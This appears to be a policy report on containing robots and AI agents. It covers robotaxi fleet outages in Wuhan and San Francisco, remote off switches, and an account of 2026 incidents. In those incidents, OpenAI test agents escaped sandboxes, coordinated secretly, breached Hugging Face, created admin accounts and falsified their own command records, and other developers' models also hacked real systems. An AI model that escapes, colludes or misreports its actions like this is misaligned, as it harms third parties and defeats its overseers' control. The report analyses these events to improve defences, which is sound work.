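On the evening of 31 March 2026, a large part of the self-driving taxi fleet that the Chinese technology company Baidu runs in Wuhan as Apollo Go stopped where it was. Reuters (2026) cites a traffic police officer's figure of at least 100 cars, while the Chinese news portal 凤凰网科技 estimates 80 to 100 in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026). Some stood in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides, according to The Next Web (2026). The police reported no injuries, but 凤凰网科技 mentions several rear-end collisions by drivers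 who couldn't avoid the stopped cars. Brettin and colleagues had simulated this kind of crash a year earlier.

The cars probably stopped because they lost contact with Baidu's servers. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, quotes Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, who thought this more likely than a failure of the driving software because so many cars stopped at once. 凤凰网科技 states it as fact, and adds that the lost contact triggered the cars' "minimal risk strategy", which was to stop on the spot. Baidu had not published the cause or its corrections five months later, according to 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), so the explanation is unconfirmed. The Next Web wrote that the cars "did not activate an emergency protocol", but if 凤凰网科技 is right, they followed one by stopping in the middle lane.

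That protocol is defensible for one car with a broken sensor, since other drivers can get round it and staff can reach it in twenty minutes. It doesn't work for a hundred cars at once, because nobody keeps a hundred recovery crews on standby, and the failure that stops the cars also takes away the monitoring and advice that would help clear them.

The passengers' experiences differed a great deal. Lu Guanggu told Wang's outlet, Jiemian News, that his car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road and a twenty-minute journey took nearly two hours. His calls to customer service went unanswered, and he waited half an hour before an automatic announcement cited a "network issue". The doors would open, but he stayed inside because of the passing traffic. Another passenger, whom 金融科技日报 quotes from a Chinese newspaper, pressed the emergency button, spoke to a person within seconds and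 got out. A third said that the system repeatedly disconnected him and he had to call the hotline more than twenty times, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). The button evidently worked for some people, so the voice connection can't have failed everywhere. Having too few staff to answer a hundred simultaneous calls would explain the difference as well as a technical fault would.

Zhu thought that the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. A draft of China's mandatory safety standard for automated driving, completed on 16 June 2026, points the same way. According to 凤凰网科技, it would require a car to find a reasonable response with its own system when communication is unstable or remote help fails. (The outage also preceded a nationwide halt on new robotaxi permits, which Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, describes.)

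An operator that discovers a dangerous fault and deliberately cuts the link to every car will get much the same result as in Wuhan if its cars are built to stop on the spot. That can still be the right decision if the cars are hitting people. But if they sometimes misread a closed motorway ramp, a hundred stationary cars in fast traffic are probably the greater danger.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

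Three months before Wuhan, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and turned off the traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the reply.

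At first, experts consulted by Axios suspected that the mobile network had failed. In a filing to California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) instead reports that requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. By this account, the link worked, but there weren't enough people to answer the requests. A heartbeat timer wouldn't have been triggered, since the signals kept arriving.

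Axios reported in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 cars. A team that size could quickly fall behind. In a hypothetical case where each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 people can handle 140 requests a minute. If 200 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait more than four minutes at a junction while other drivers try to get past.

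Three figures from that night have circulated widely, and all three hold up, though people have often misquoted the first:

- About 1,600 stoppages. Waymo's filing gives 1,593 between noon and 11 p.m. These are stops of at least two minutes, not cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transport authority, both write of more than 1,500 robotaxis, but only 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at all, so many must have stopped more than once. Waymo adds that some of the stops had ordinary causes such as congestion.
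- About 60 cars moved by hand. A Waymo spokesman told KQED of 62 retrievals by the company's roadside staff or tow trucks, and of two cases in which police or firefighters had to move a car. SFCTA gives at least 63 in all. Waymo's statement that over 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself fits either number.
- A 53-minute hold. KQED reports that one of the city's emergency dispatchers waited that long on Waymo's hotline for first responders. Since July 2026 California law has allowed thirty seconds.

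According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives declined to tell the city's supervisors how long the cars blocked the road. Without those durations, the count of stoppages is hard to interpret, because a three-minute wait on an empty side street counts the same as an hour in front of a fire station. In the worst cases SFCTA reports, an ambulance lost 40 minutes and Waymo cars blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

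The city had no quick way to get the cars moved. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) recounts that Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. about a car that was keeping a fire engine from an active fire, and that he kept sending locations for three hours. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55, then told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. This was a much better way to withdraw a fleet than Wuhan's sudden halt, but it was possible only because the link still worked.

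Waymo has since added an alert for sudden jumps in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer of them. Both should help in the next power cut, but the blackout notice has to reach the cars over the network, so it may not arrive after an earthquake that brings down the mobile masts. Philip Koopman had that case in mind when he called the power cut "just a shot across the bow" in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). He and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, want companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size, to show that they can handle large-scale failures. That seems sensible, since the cars' cautious behaviour caused a blockage only because there were so many of them.

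### Does every public robot need a remote off switch?

A remote off switch is a command that someone at a distance can send to stop a machine. The argument that every robot in a public place should have one needs six premises:

1. Some robots will behave dangerously without detecting it themselves.
2. The people nearby often can't stop them.
3. Someone at a distance will learn of the danger in time.
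4. The stop command will reach the robot, and the robot will obey it.
5. The robot is less dangerous stopped than moving.
6. The switch prevents more harm than it makes possible.

Robots can be dangerous without detecting it, and the people nearby are often helpless, as the operator in Shaoxing was. Whether someone far away learns of the danger in time depends on the monitoring. A single kick is over before an employee in another city has looked at the right screen, whereas a robotaxi that keeps driving towards a fire scene leaves minutes to act. Stopping doesn't always help, as with the car that stopped in front of the ambulance, so a remote switch should put the machine into its safe state rather than simply cut the power.

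The stop command can also fail to arrive because a tunnel blocks the signal, a mast loses power, or someone jams the frequency. A heartbeat timer solves this by stopping the robot when it no longer receives a regular signal. But then any tunnel that blocks the signal will also stop the robot, and so can anyone with a cheap jammer. The designer has to choose between a robot that sometimes can't be reached and one that often stops unnecessarily. A two-kilogram robot can probably be allowed to keep running without a signal, but a remotely driven lorry can't.

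A remote switch may not reach a robot whose operator is standing next to it. Many small robots take commands directly from a nearby phone or handset and don't need the internet. If the two suspects in Cologne were steering their robot that way, a command from the manufacturer would have had no effect while it was offline. Anyone planning to misuse a robot would keep it offline. The manufacturer could require each robot to check in with its servers before moving, but then a server failure would stop every robot of that make, much as the lost connection probably stopped the cars in Wuhan.

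The worst case is that a stranger takes over the switch, and recent security research makes this a practical concern. In 2025 researchers disclosed a Bluetooth flaw in robots from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree that let attackers control them and spread the attack from one robot to another, according to OECD's *Unitree Robot Bluetooth Flaw Exposes Thousands to Remote Takeover*. In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme published another flaw that gave him full control of Unitree's G1 humanoid from Bluetooth range. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that he also thought an attack could spread between robots, but had tested this only on two robots in one room. Unitree corrected its cloud service in July and released new robot software on 1 September.

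Other flaws could be exploited from any distance. OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* describes one that exposed about 7,000 robot vacuum cleaners from the drone maker DJI. Until the company corrected it, strangers could have steered them and watched through their cameras. A lawnmower can do much more physical harm than a vacuum cleaner. According to OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers*, the researcher Andreas Makris, who was in Germany, took control of a Yarbo mower in the United States and nearly ran over a journalist in a demonstration.

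The most relevant case for off switches is the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics that armed forces and security teams use. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports on a Spanish government advisory about three flaws in the robot. One let outsiders on the robot's own wireless network send it commands, including the emergency stop, and another let an attacker lock out the real operator. Together, these flaws could leave outsiders able to stop the robot when its operator could not. The advisory listed no fix.

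A new public database lists 255 flaws specific to robots. It has confirmed evidence of a correction for only 127, and it rates 81 as flaws that could seriously affect people's physical safety. These figures show that a manufacturer can't assume its stop command will stay private. They can't be used to estimate how likely a takeover is, because they count known flaws rather than attacks, and researchers may look hardest at badly protected machines.

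Disabling a link also defends against a takeover, but only if the attacker is using that link. If strangers reach a robot vacuum cleaner through the manufacturer's servers, the manufacturer can block them there without waiting for owners to install anything. If an attacker is connected over Bluetooth from a few metres away and the operator cuts the robot's internet connection, the attacker keeps control and the robot can no longer receive a fix.

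The argument for a remote off switch is therefore convincing for machines that work out of sight of their operator's staff, such as robotaxis and delivery robots, because the nearest employee may be half an hour away. It doesn't establish that every public robot needs one. For a humanoid at a trade fair, giving a second handset to a colleague who stands out of reach does the same job with less exposure to strangers. Every public robot does need a way to be stopped that works without a network.

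A remote switch should have narrow powers, as under Germany's law on self-driving cars. The car normally determines when it needs help, and the control centre may contact it unasked only to order a safe stop in special cases such as a cyberattack, according to VentureBeat's *Regulators know teleoperation is a must-have for self-driving vehicles to succeed*. An attacker who gained this power could stop cars but not steer them. An operator could also let one employee stop a single car but require two to stop the fleet. This would take a few seconds longer but make it harder for someone with one stolen password to repeat what happened in Wuhan.

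### Who can cut the link, and what they can see

At least four organisations can disable a robot's connection, and the street may be visible to only one of them:

| Who | What they can cut | What they can see beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | One machine, a group or its whole fleet | Position, camera pictures and passengers, as long as monitoring works |
| Developer | Every machine that depends on its servers, including those of other operators | Software versions and fault reports, but often not the surroundings |
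| Mobile network | One SIM card, or every device in an area | Roughly where the device is and how much data it sends |
| Cloud host | The servers and accounts that the operator or developer rents | Server load and network traffic, but nothing of the street |

The operator should normally decide whether to disable the link, because it can first check whether the car is on a level crossing. The developer has to step in when the same fault affects several operators, but it should first ask them where their machines are. A developer that is also the operator, as Waymo and Baidu are in these cases, has the operator's information as well as its own, so it doesn't need to ask.

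A mobile network company can block one robot's SIM card without affecting anyone else, if it knows which card to block. Switching off a whole mast would also cut off bystanders trying to call an ambulance. A robot with SIM cards from two networks, a sensible precaution against dropouts, would stay connected through the other if only one blocked it.

The cloud host is the party most likely to stop a fleet by mistake. Suppose its security team sees a customer's account sending out strange traffic and suspends the account, as would be reasonable for a hacked web shop. If the customer runs robotaxis that stop when they lose their servers, the team has halted all of them without knowing that they exist. Operators can guard against this with little effort by telling their hosts in advance which accounts control moving machines and agreeing on a number to call before suspending one.

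When there is time, the operator should use the link to park the machine, confirm that it has stopped in a tolerable place, and copy the log before disconnecting. If an attacker is already sending commands, the operator has to disconnect first, even though it won't see where the machine stops. Disconnecting first is often an easier choice with a software agent, which won't block a road when it loses its network.

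## Containing AI agents that reach the open internet

Once an agent has reached the internet, responders can't stop it by acting in just one place. The model runs on its developer's servers, its commands take effect on other people's computers, and the files and accounts it leaves there can remain after it stops running. Cutting the network connection is a good start, but it solves only part of the problem.

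### Five steps and what they miss

A run is one agent's attempt at one task. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let a person or a program into an account. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and whoever has them and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. With these terms, containment for software comes down to five steps:

| Step | What it stops | What it leaves undone |
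| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop the runs | The agents' own work, including whatever they were about to do | Programs and accounts they have already left on other computers; staff can also start the same test again |
| Cut outbound network access | New commands and data leaving the sandbox | Agents can keep working on internal systems, and anything already sent stays outside |
| Revoke credentials | Use of every key the responders know about | Keys whose theft nobody has noticed, and keys that belong to other organisations |
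| Lock the weights | New runs of that model | Runs already under way, and other models that behave the same way |
| Find copies | Runs and saved versions that the other steps missed | Doubt, because a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that nothing is there |

With the right tools, the developer can stop runs and cut network access in minutes. Revoking credentials takes longer because it partly depends on other people. The developer can cancel its own keys, but if an agent has obtained a key to someone's account at another company, only that company or the account's owner can cancel it. Containment therefore includes notifying them, because the key may still work after the agent has stopped.

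Responders also have to choose between speed and evidence. Wiping a machine removes whatever the agent left there, along with the traces that would show which other machines it used. Copying the storage first preserves those traces, but it gives an agent that is still running more time to act.

### Warnings before the break-in

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. The models ran as agents in sandboxes, with some of the usual safeguards removed so that the tests would show their full ability. Some of the agents got onto the internet through flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software packages.

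OpenAI's staff had several chances to react before the serious harm began. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents that were supposed to work alone left each other notes. The team also saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to the right test and also found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. They may have thought hacking alerts were normal during a hacking test.

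Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the internal service and took it down. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC the next day. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version came online at 01:16 on 6 July, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. By 00:06 on 8 July, agents were on the internet again.

The responders closed the known way in and cancelled the keys, which would have been a decent clean-up after an ordinary intruder. But these intruders came from OpenAI's own test runs, and OpenAI started more runs. The leaders of the response either didn't know about the message board or didn't understand what it meant, although two groups of colleagues had already found it. The rebuild then wiped the board from the live service, removing the clearest sign that the agents were working together.

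OpenAI concedes in its blog post on the incident that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report, published the same day, uses "could" instead. The difference matters for accountability because "should" implies that somebody made a mistake given the information available. For the alert of 27 June, "should" seems right. The responders had correctly identified what was happening, and stopping a test would have caused very little disruption compared with stopping a fleet of cars.

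### Hugging Face's response

The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The attacking agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The attack wound down after many of the runs ended early on 12 July. METR doesn't know why they ended, so there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI stopped them in response to the attack.

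Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says this happened "earlier this week", which puts detection roughly two to five days after the first data leaked. The company uses a language model to sort through security signals, and several signals together revealed the intrusion. Staff then closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. They also changed their alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed them down.

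To find out what the intruders had done, the company's staff used AI agents to analyze the full log of more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the intruders had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company estimated that this took hours instead of days. The faster analysis helped containment, because staff can't replace a stolen key until they know it was stolen.

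Hugging Face's staff first tried leading commercial models, which run on their providers' servers. The analysis required sending those models many real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a responder from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the attack data, including the credentials it contained, inside the company.

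Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, though it doesn't conclude that providers should drop their filters. That is good advice for a company that already owns the hardware. A small firm would do better to get approval in advance from a provider that exempts known defenders from some of its filters. OpenAI has such a programme, but added Hugging Face to it only after the attack. Approval in advance also leaves the victim dependent on an outside company, and in July OpenAI's own models carried out the attack.

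### From the alert to the last shutdown

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the intrusion as a customer, to find out whether its own data was safe. Neither company knew yet that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Hugging Face had written the day before that it didn't know which model the attackers had used.

OpenAI's security tool raised the decisive alert about unusual use of the internal service's credentials at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, agents began using stolen credentials at 14:43 to read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and passwords. At 16:48 an agent created a new administrator account, which responders deleted eight hours later. At 17:34 agents solved one of the hacking tasks OpenAI had set.

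In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. They then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and OpenAI's server name appeared in Hugging Face's own investigation, which confirmed that the agents had attacked Hugging Face. The same day, OpenAI blocked the hacking test everywhere, initially denied research sandboxes all outbound network access and removed the flawed service from them.

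OpenAI (2026) made the first public statement on 21 July. By 23 July, staff had reported that every run of the research model's family was shut down, and they had locked the weights. Two days later, the company stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more saved version from the same family. That version had seen little use.

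| From | To | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal team sees forbidden internet access, about 26 May | First runs stopped, 19 July | About 54 days |
| Scanning alert, 27 June | Service taken offline, 5 July | 8 days |
| Rebuilt service online, 6 July, 01:16 | Agents back on the internet, 8 July, 00:06 | 46 hours 50 minutes |
| Agents back on the internet, 8 July, 00:06 | OpenAI's alert, 19 July, 12:03 | 11 days 12 hours |
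| First data leaks from Hugging Face, 11 July, 04:38 | OpenAI's alert, 19 July, 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours |
| OpenAI's alert, 19 July, 12:03 | First runs stopped, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Hugging Face discloses, 16 July | OpenAI connects the cases, 20 July | 4 days |
| First runs stopped, 19 July | Last known version shut down, 29 July | 10 days |

The eight days before the alert did more damage than the delay of five and a half hours. During those eight days, Hugging Face detected the intrusion, cleaned up and told the public without help from the company whose agents had caused it. The five-and-a-half-hour delay is the easiest to criticise because its exact times are known, but it did no further harm to Hugging Face, where the attack had ended six days earlier.

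The four days between Hugging Face's public statement and OpenAI's discovery of the link are harder to judge. The statement described a swarm of AI agents in short-lived sandboxes, and OpenAI had recently rebuilt a service that its own agents had broken into. The resemblance is strong in hindsight, but the people who read the statement may not have known about the break-in, and the leaders who did know had treated it as damage to a single service. A quick search of OpenAI's network records for traffic to Hugging Face on 17 July would probably have connected the cases sooner. A developer running hacking tests can reasonably make such a search whenever someone reports an AI-driven attack.

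The saved version found on 29 July shows how hard it is to find copies. OpenAI owned every computer involved and knew what it was looking for, but still took six days after the reported shutdown to find it. On 28 July, OpenAI had told the public that the research prototype was deactivated, encrypted and closed to researchers. That may well have been true of the main version, but a related version was still available.

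### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

The new response protocol mainly sets out who must act on an alert and how fast. OpenAI is extending monitors that read a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works. It aims to notify staff of worrying activity within 30 minutes after a monitor flags it. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI expects the paged teams to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

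OpenAI is also writing severity levels for different kinds of behaviour, and rules on which teams must take part, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It is building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page, and a tool to halt all tests of one kind across the company. If that tool had existed on 19 July, responders wouldn't have had to disable the hacking test piece by piece into the next day.

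If the thirty-minute rule had been in force on 19 July, a page at 12:03 would have led to a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents began reading the stored secrets. Even if the alert had taken another half-hour to reach someone, the pause would have come at 13:03.

It's less clear that the rule would have worked on 27 June. The responders had correctly explained the alert, so it wasn't a false positive in the usual sense, and a strict reading of the rule would have required a pause. But a tired engineer could easily reason that a hacking test produces hacking alerts and mark this one as false. The rule needs to state explicitly that "the test caused it" is no reason to carry on, because an agent that scans the company's own network instead of attacking its assigned target is no longer doing the test.

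These agents can also do a lot in thirty minutes. On 11 July, 26 minutes after the first data leaked from Hugging Face, working keys to its systems were on the message board, where hundreds of other agents could use them. Pausing first and investigating afterwards would be safer, and pausing a test run does little harm beyond delaying the research.

How much work such a rule creates depends on the number of false alarms. Suppose a developer launches 30,000 agents and a monitor wrongly raises a severe alert for one in 10,000. Staff get three needless pages, which is tolerable. At one in 100 they get 300, which would take 150 hours to handle at half an hour each. People would soon dismiss the alerts without reading them, much as the on-call staff in June may have learned to expect noise from this test.

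OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. These monitors weren't running on the hacking tests at the time. The claim is plausible, since the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI tuned the monitors during the investigation to recognise the behaviour that the incident had revealed, so agents that misbehave in a new way may be harder to catch.

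### What the outside reviewers could check

METR and Redwood Research studied how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, and made no findings about OpenAI's response. In the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, lists the effectiveness of the safeguards, of OpenAI's investigation and of its planned fixes as out of scope.

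Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the reviewers to examine the period from 7 to 13 July. METR's own account gives a start date of 26 June, but almost all the records that the team read date from 7 July or later. In both accounts, the period ends six days before OpenAI's alert. OpenAI is therefore the only source for what staff knew on 27 June and why it took five and a half hours to stop the runs on 19 July. Hugging Face's account independently supports only the parts of OpenAI's account that concern Hugging Face.

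The review was serious within its limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 full records of runs, including the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment, but it accepted free model use from OpenAI that it values at roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information, and METR reports that nothing important to its conclusions was removed without a note. METR also admits that it worried while drafting that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. It stands by its conclusions, but that worry is a good reason not to rely on invited reviews alone. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigations to establish, among other things, which safeguards were active.

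The team found that the agents had tried to disguise their own records because they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would read them for signs of cheating. In more than 7 per cent of the records the team examined, an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. These were all small, easily spotted trials, and the team found no successful change to the original records. But a responder who relies on an agent's own record to decide what to contain could miss a computer that the agent reached. Records from the network and the victim's servers are a useful check because they don't pass through the agent's sandbox.

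### How the number of victims grew

After the agents were stopped, OpenAI still had to find out whom they had reached. On 28 July it listed four accounts on four outside services that the models had used during the Hugging Face attack, and a few more from other tests. It has since been reviewing earlier activity, working back from July month by month. By 26 September the company had notified over 100 organisations about its agents' activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

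This isn't a count of 100 break-ins. OpenAI's categories range from getting round access controls to what it calls "agent spam", which means agents posting on other people's websites and leaving the owners to clean up. The Hugging Face intrusion is still the most severe case of its kind that the company has found, as stated in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. (Who pays for the cleaning up is a matter of liability law.)

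The agents had also sent out some of OpenAI's own data. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports 53 cases in which they posted user-supplied images to image-hosting sites at unlisted links. OpenAI got most of the images taken down and was working on the rest. None of the five containment steps deals with this, since someone may have saved a copy of an image before it was deleted. The best a developer can do is get the images taken down quickly and tell the users who supplied them.

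In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident the company hadn't disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Two weeks later, OpenAI published six more incidents, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The forum's owners needed to know about the hijacking, even if it looked minor to OpenAI, because only they could check what the agents had changed.

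### Anthropic's search and its gap

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched more than 141,000 runs of its own hacking tests. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which its models had got into real systems without permission. Anthropic said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Meta has since reported that its models also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios.

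The misunderstanding changes the problem for responders. OpenAI's agents had to defeat a barrier, which a monitor could detect. In Anthropic's tests, the barrier staff were counting on wasn't there, so a model could reach a stranger's computer without triggering an escape alarm. The simplest safeguard is to have the test environment try to reach an outside address before each batch of runs, and to cancel the batch if it succeeds.

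Anthropic's first search was also incomplete. According to its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic searched the runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and used AI agents because there was a lot of material and it wanted to disclose quickly. In August, while gathering records for METR, staff noticed that another set of runs had also had internet access. They searched that set and found a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had got into an outside system in January 2026.

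By then about seven months had passed, so there was no activity left to stop. Anthropic could only tell the owner of the affected system, where material left by the agent might have remained since the winter. It was still right to publish the first three cases without waiting for a perfect search, because those owners needed the warning. But a developer that has searched only where it expects trouble should say so when it announces a total number of cases.

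These are probably not the only cases. In May 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, METR published a report on AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, the report counted 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some involving sandbox escapes. The count comes from material the four companies chose to share, so it can't show how often such incidents happen or which company has the worst problem.

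### Would the wider plans have worked?

"Loss of control" usually means that an AI system acts outside anyone's control and people can't easily regain control of it. Most plans for it address a worse case than the one in July 2026, when the models ran on their developer's own computers and staff were able to stop them.

Ordinary computer-security schemes would have helped only if people had applied them to the agents. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* describes the older NIST guide as placing containment after detection and analysis. On 27 June OpenAI detected the activity and analysed it correctly, but did not contain it. The scheme has the right stages, though somebody still has to decide how unusual activity must be to justify a stop.

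*AIR*, the framework for agents, puts recovery before eradication, and events in early July illustrate the risk of that order. OpenAI restored its service within hours and resumed the tests before it had addressed why the agents kept attacking the service. Recovering first makes sense for a hospital system that patients need that night, but a hacking test can wait until someone understands the cause.

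The measures that *AI Security Priorities* lists for developers suit this case better. OpenAI could revoke the agents' access and restrict what they could do, and eventually did both. Returning to an earlier, safe version of the model would have helped little, since the main model was a research prototype that no customer depended on. The prototype also fell outside the EU AI Act's duties to report serious incidents with the most powerful general-purpose models. Those duties begin once a model is on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out, and this one never was.

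RAND, an American research institute, published two works in 2025 on larger emergencies. One of them, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, covers what governments and developers should prepare, including how to get warnings from the people who notice a problem to the people who can act. OpenAI failed to do this in June and July. A government hotline wouldn't have helped on 27 June, though, because the on-call staff saw nothing worth reporting even to their own leadership.

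The other work, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines last resorts against an AI system that has spread around the world. It expresses scepticism about all three options it covers, which are shutting down the internet, destroying electronics with an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, and building specialised AI to fight the rogue system. The first two would have been far out of proportion against the July agents, since cutting off one company's research network was enough. The open-weight model that Hugging Face used to trace the intruders is a modest real counterpart to the third, although it only read logs.

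### Copies on machines nobody has identified

If an agent had copied a model's weights to a computer outside OpenAI and the copy was running there, stopping OpenAI's runs, cutting its network and locking its weights would not affect the copy. The first chance to prevent this is during the transfer, because weights are large. A one-terabyte file would take about two and a quarter hours to send at one gigabit per second, and an alarm on unusual amounts of outgoing data should detect it. At a hundredth of that speed, the transfer would take a little over nine days and be much easier to miss. In July, agents were on the internet for longer than that, eleven and a half days, before OpenAI's alert.

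OpenAI's plan to detect unusual volumes of outgoing data needs to count the total sent over weeks as well as the transfer rate at any moment. A fixed limit on the total data a sandbox can ever send would be simpler, since there is little reason to send a terabyte anywhere during a hacking test.

Once a copy of the model is out, the developer has to rely on others to help contain it. A large model needs expensive chips, and most of those are in data centres whose owners know which customers are using them. The developer could tell these companies what the copy's activity looks like and ask them to search for it. They would need to agree in advance whom to call and how to check that a request is real and not a trick to get a competitor's account suspended. The search would miss a copy running on privately owned machines or in a country whose companies don't cooperate.

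Potential victims can defend themselves without finding the copy. Hugging Face stopped an attack before it knew which model was behind it or where that model was running, by closing the flaws, replacing the keys and removing the intruders from its machines. If a copy escaped, the most useful thing its developer could do in the first hour would probably be to send every likely target the list of stolen keys and known flaws, even before knowing how the copy got out.

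This kind of defence has to succeed at every organisation the copy targets, and it has to continue indefinitely because the copy could come back a month later with a new method. Hugging Face's attackers, by contrast, were gone for good once OpenAI shut them down. This defence also works better for companies with security staff. A small web forum may have nobody who could use a list of stolen keys, so its hosting company would have to act for it.

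## Recall and withdrawal when the product is software

When nobody can reach a system any more, the last resort is to defend every possible victim. A developer that can still reach a system it has released has easier options. It can correct the system, switch it off or stop supplying it. European and American law both use the term "recall" for this situation, but with different meanings.

### Two legal meanings

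Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines the recall of an AI system as any measure that aims to return it to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use once deployers have it. Withdrawal is any measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Suppose a manufacturer discovers that its humanoid robot sometimes grips people's arms too hard. A withdrawal would stop the sale of robots in dealers' warehouses but wouldn't affect those already in use in hotels. The manufacturer would need to recall those, which could mean collecting them or disabling them remotely.

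Neither definition mentions correcting the software. Article 20 of the Act requires the provider of a non-compliant high-risk system to bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. A correction is therefore an alternative to a recall. If the manufacturer patches the hotel robots overnight and they return to service the next morning, it has not recalled them under the European definition.

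Under US vehicle law, by contrast, a manufacturer's duties start with a fault. A manufacturer that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects vehicle safety must notify NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, and the owners, and must remedy the defect for free. The same applies to a vehicle that fails a federal safety standard. This procedure is usually called a "safety recall". The remedy can be a repair, a replacement or a refund. A software download counts as a repair, so a recalled car may not have to be taken anywhere.

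The EU AI Act's wording on recall and withdrawal fits robotaxis badly. Waymo develops the driving system and also runs the cars, so it has no separate deployer to recall them from and no dealer's stock to withdraw. The Act leaves most requirements for cars to the EU's vehicle-approval law, but a company that keeps its delivery robots and sells only deliveries would raise the same problem. If its robots counted as high-risk, the duty to correct or disable them would still apply, because it also covers systems a provider puts into service for its own use.

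### Is it the wrong word for a download?

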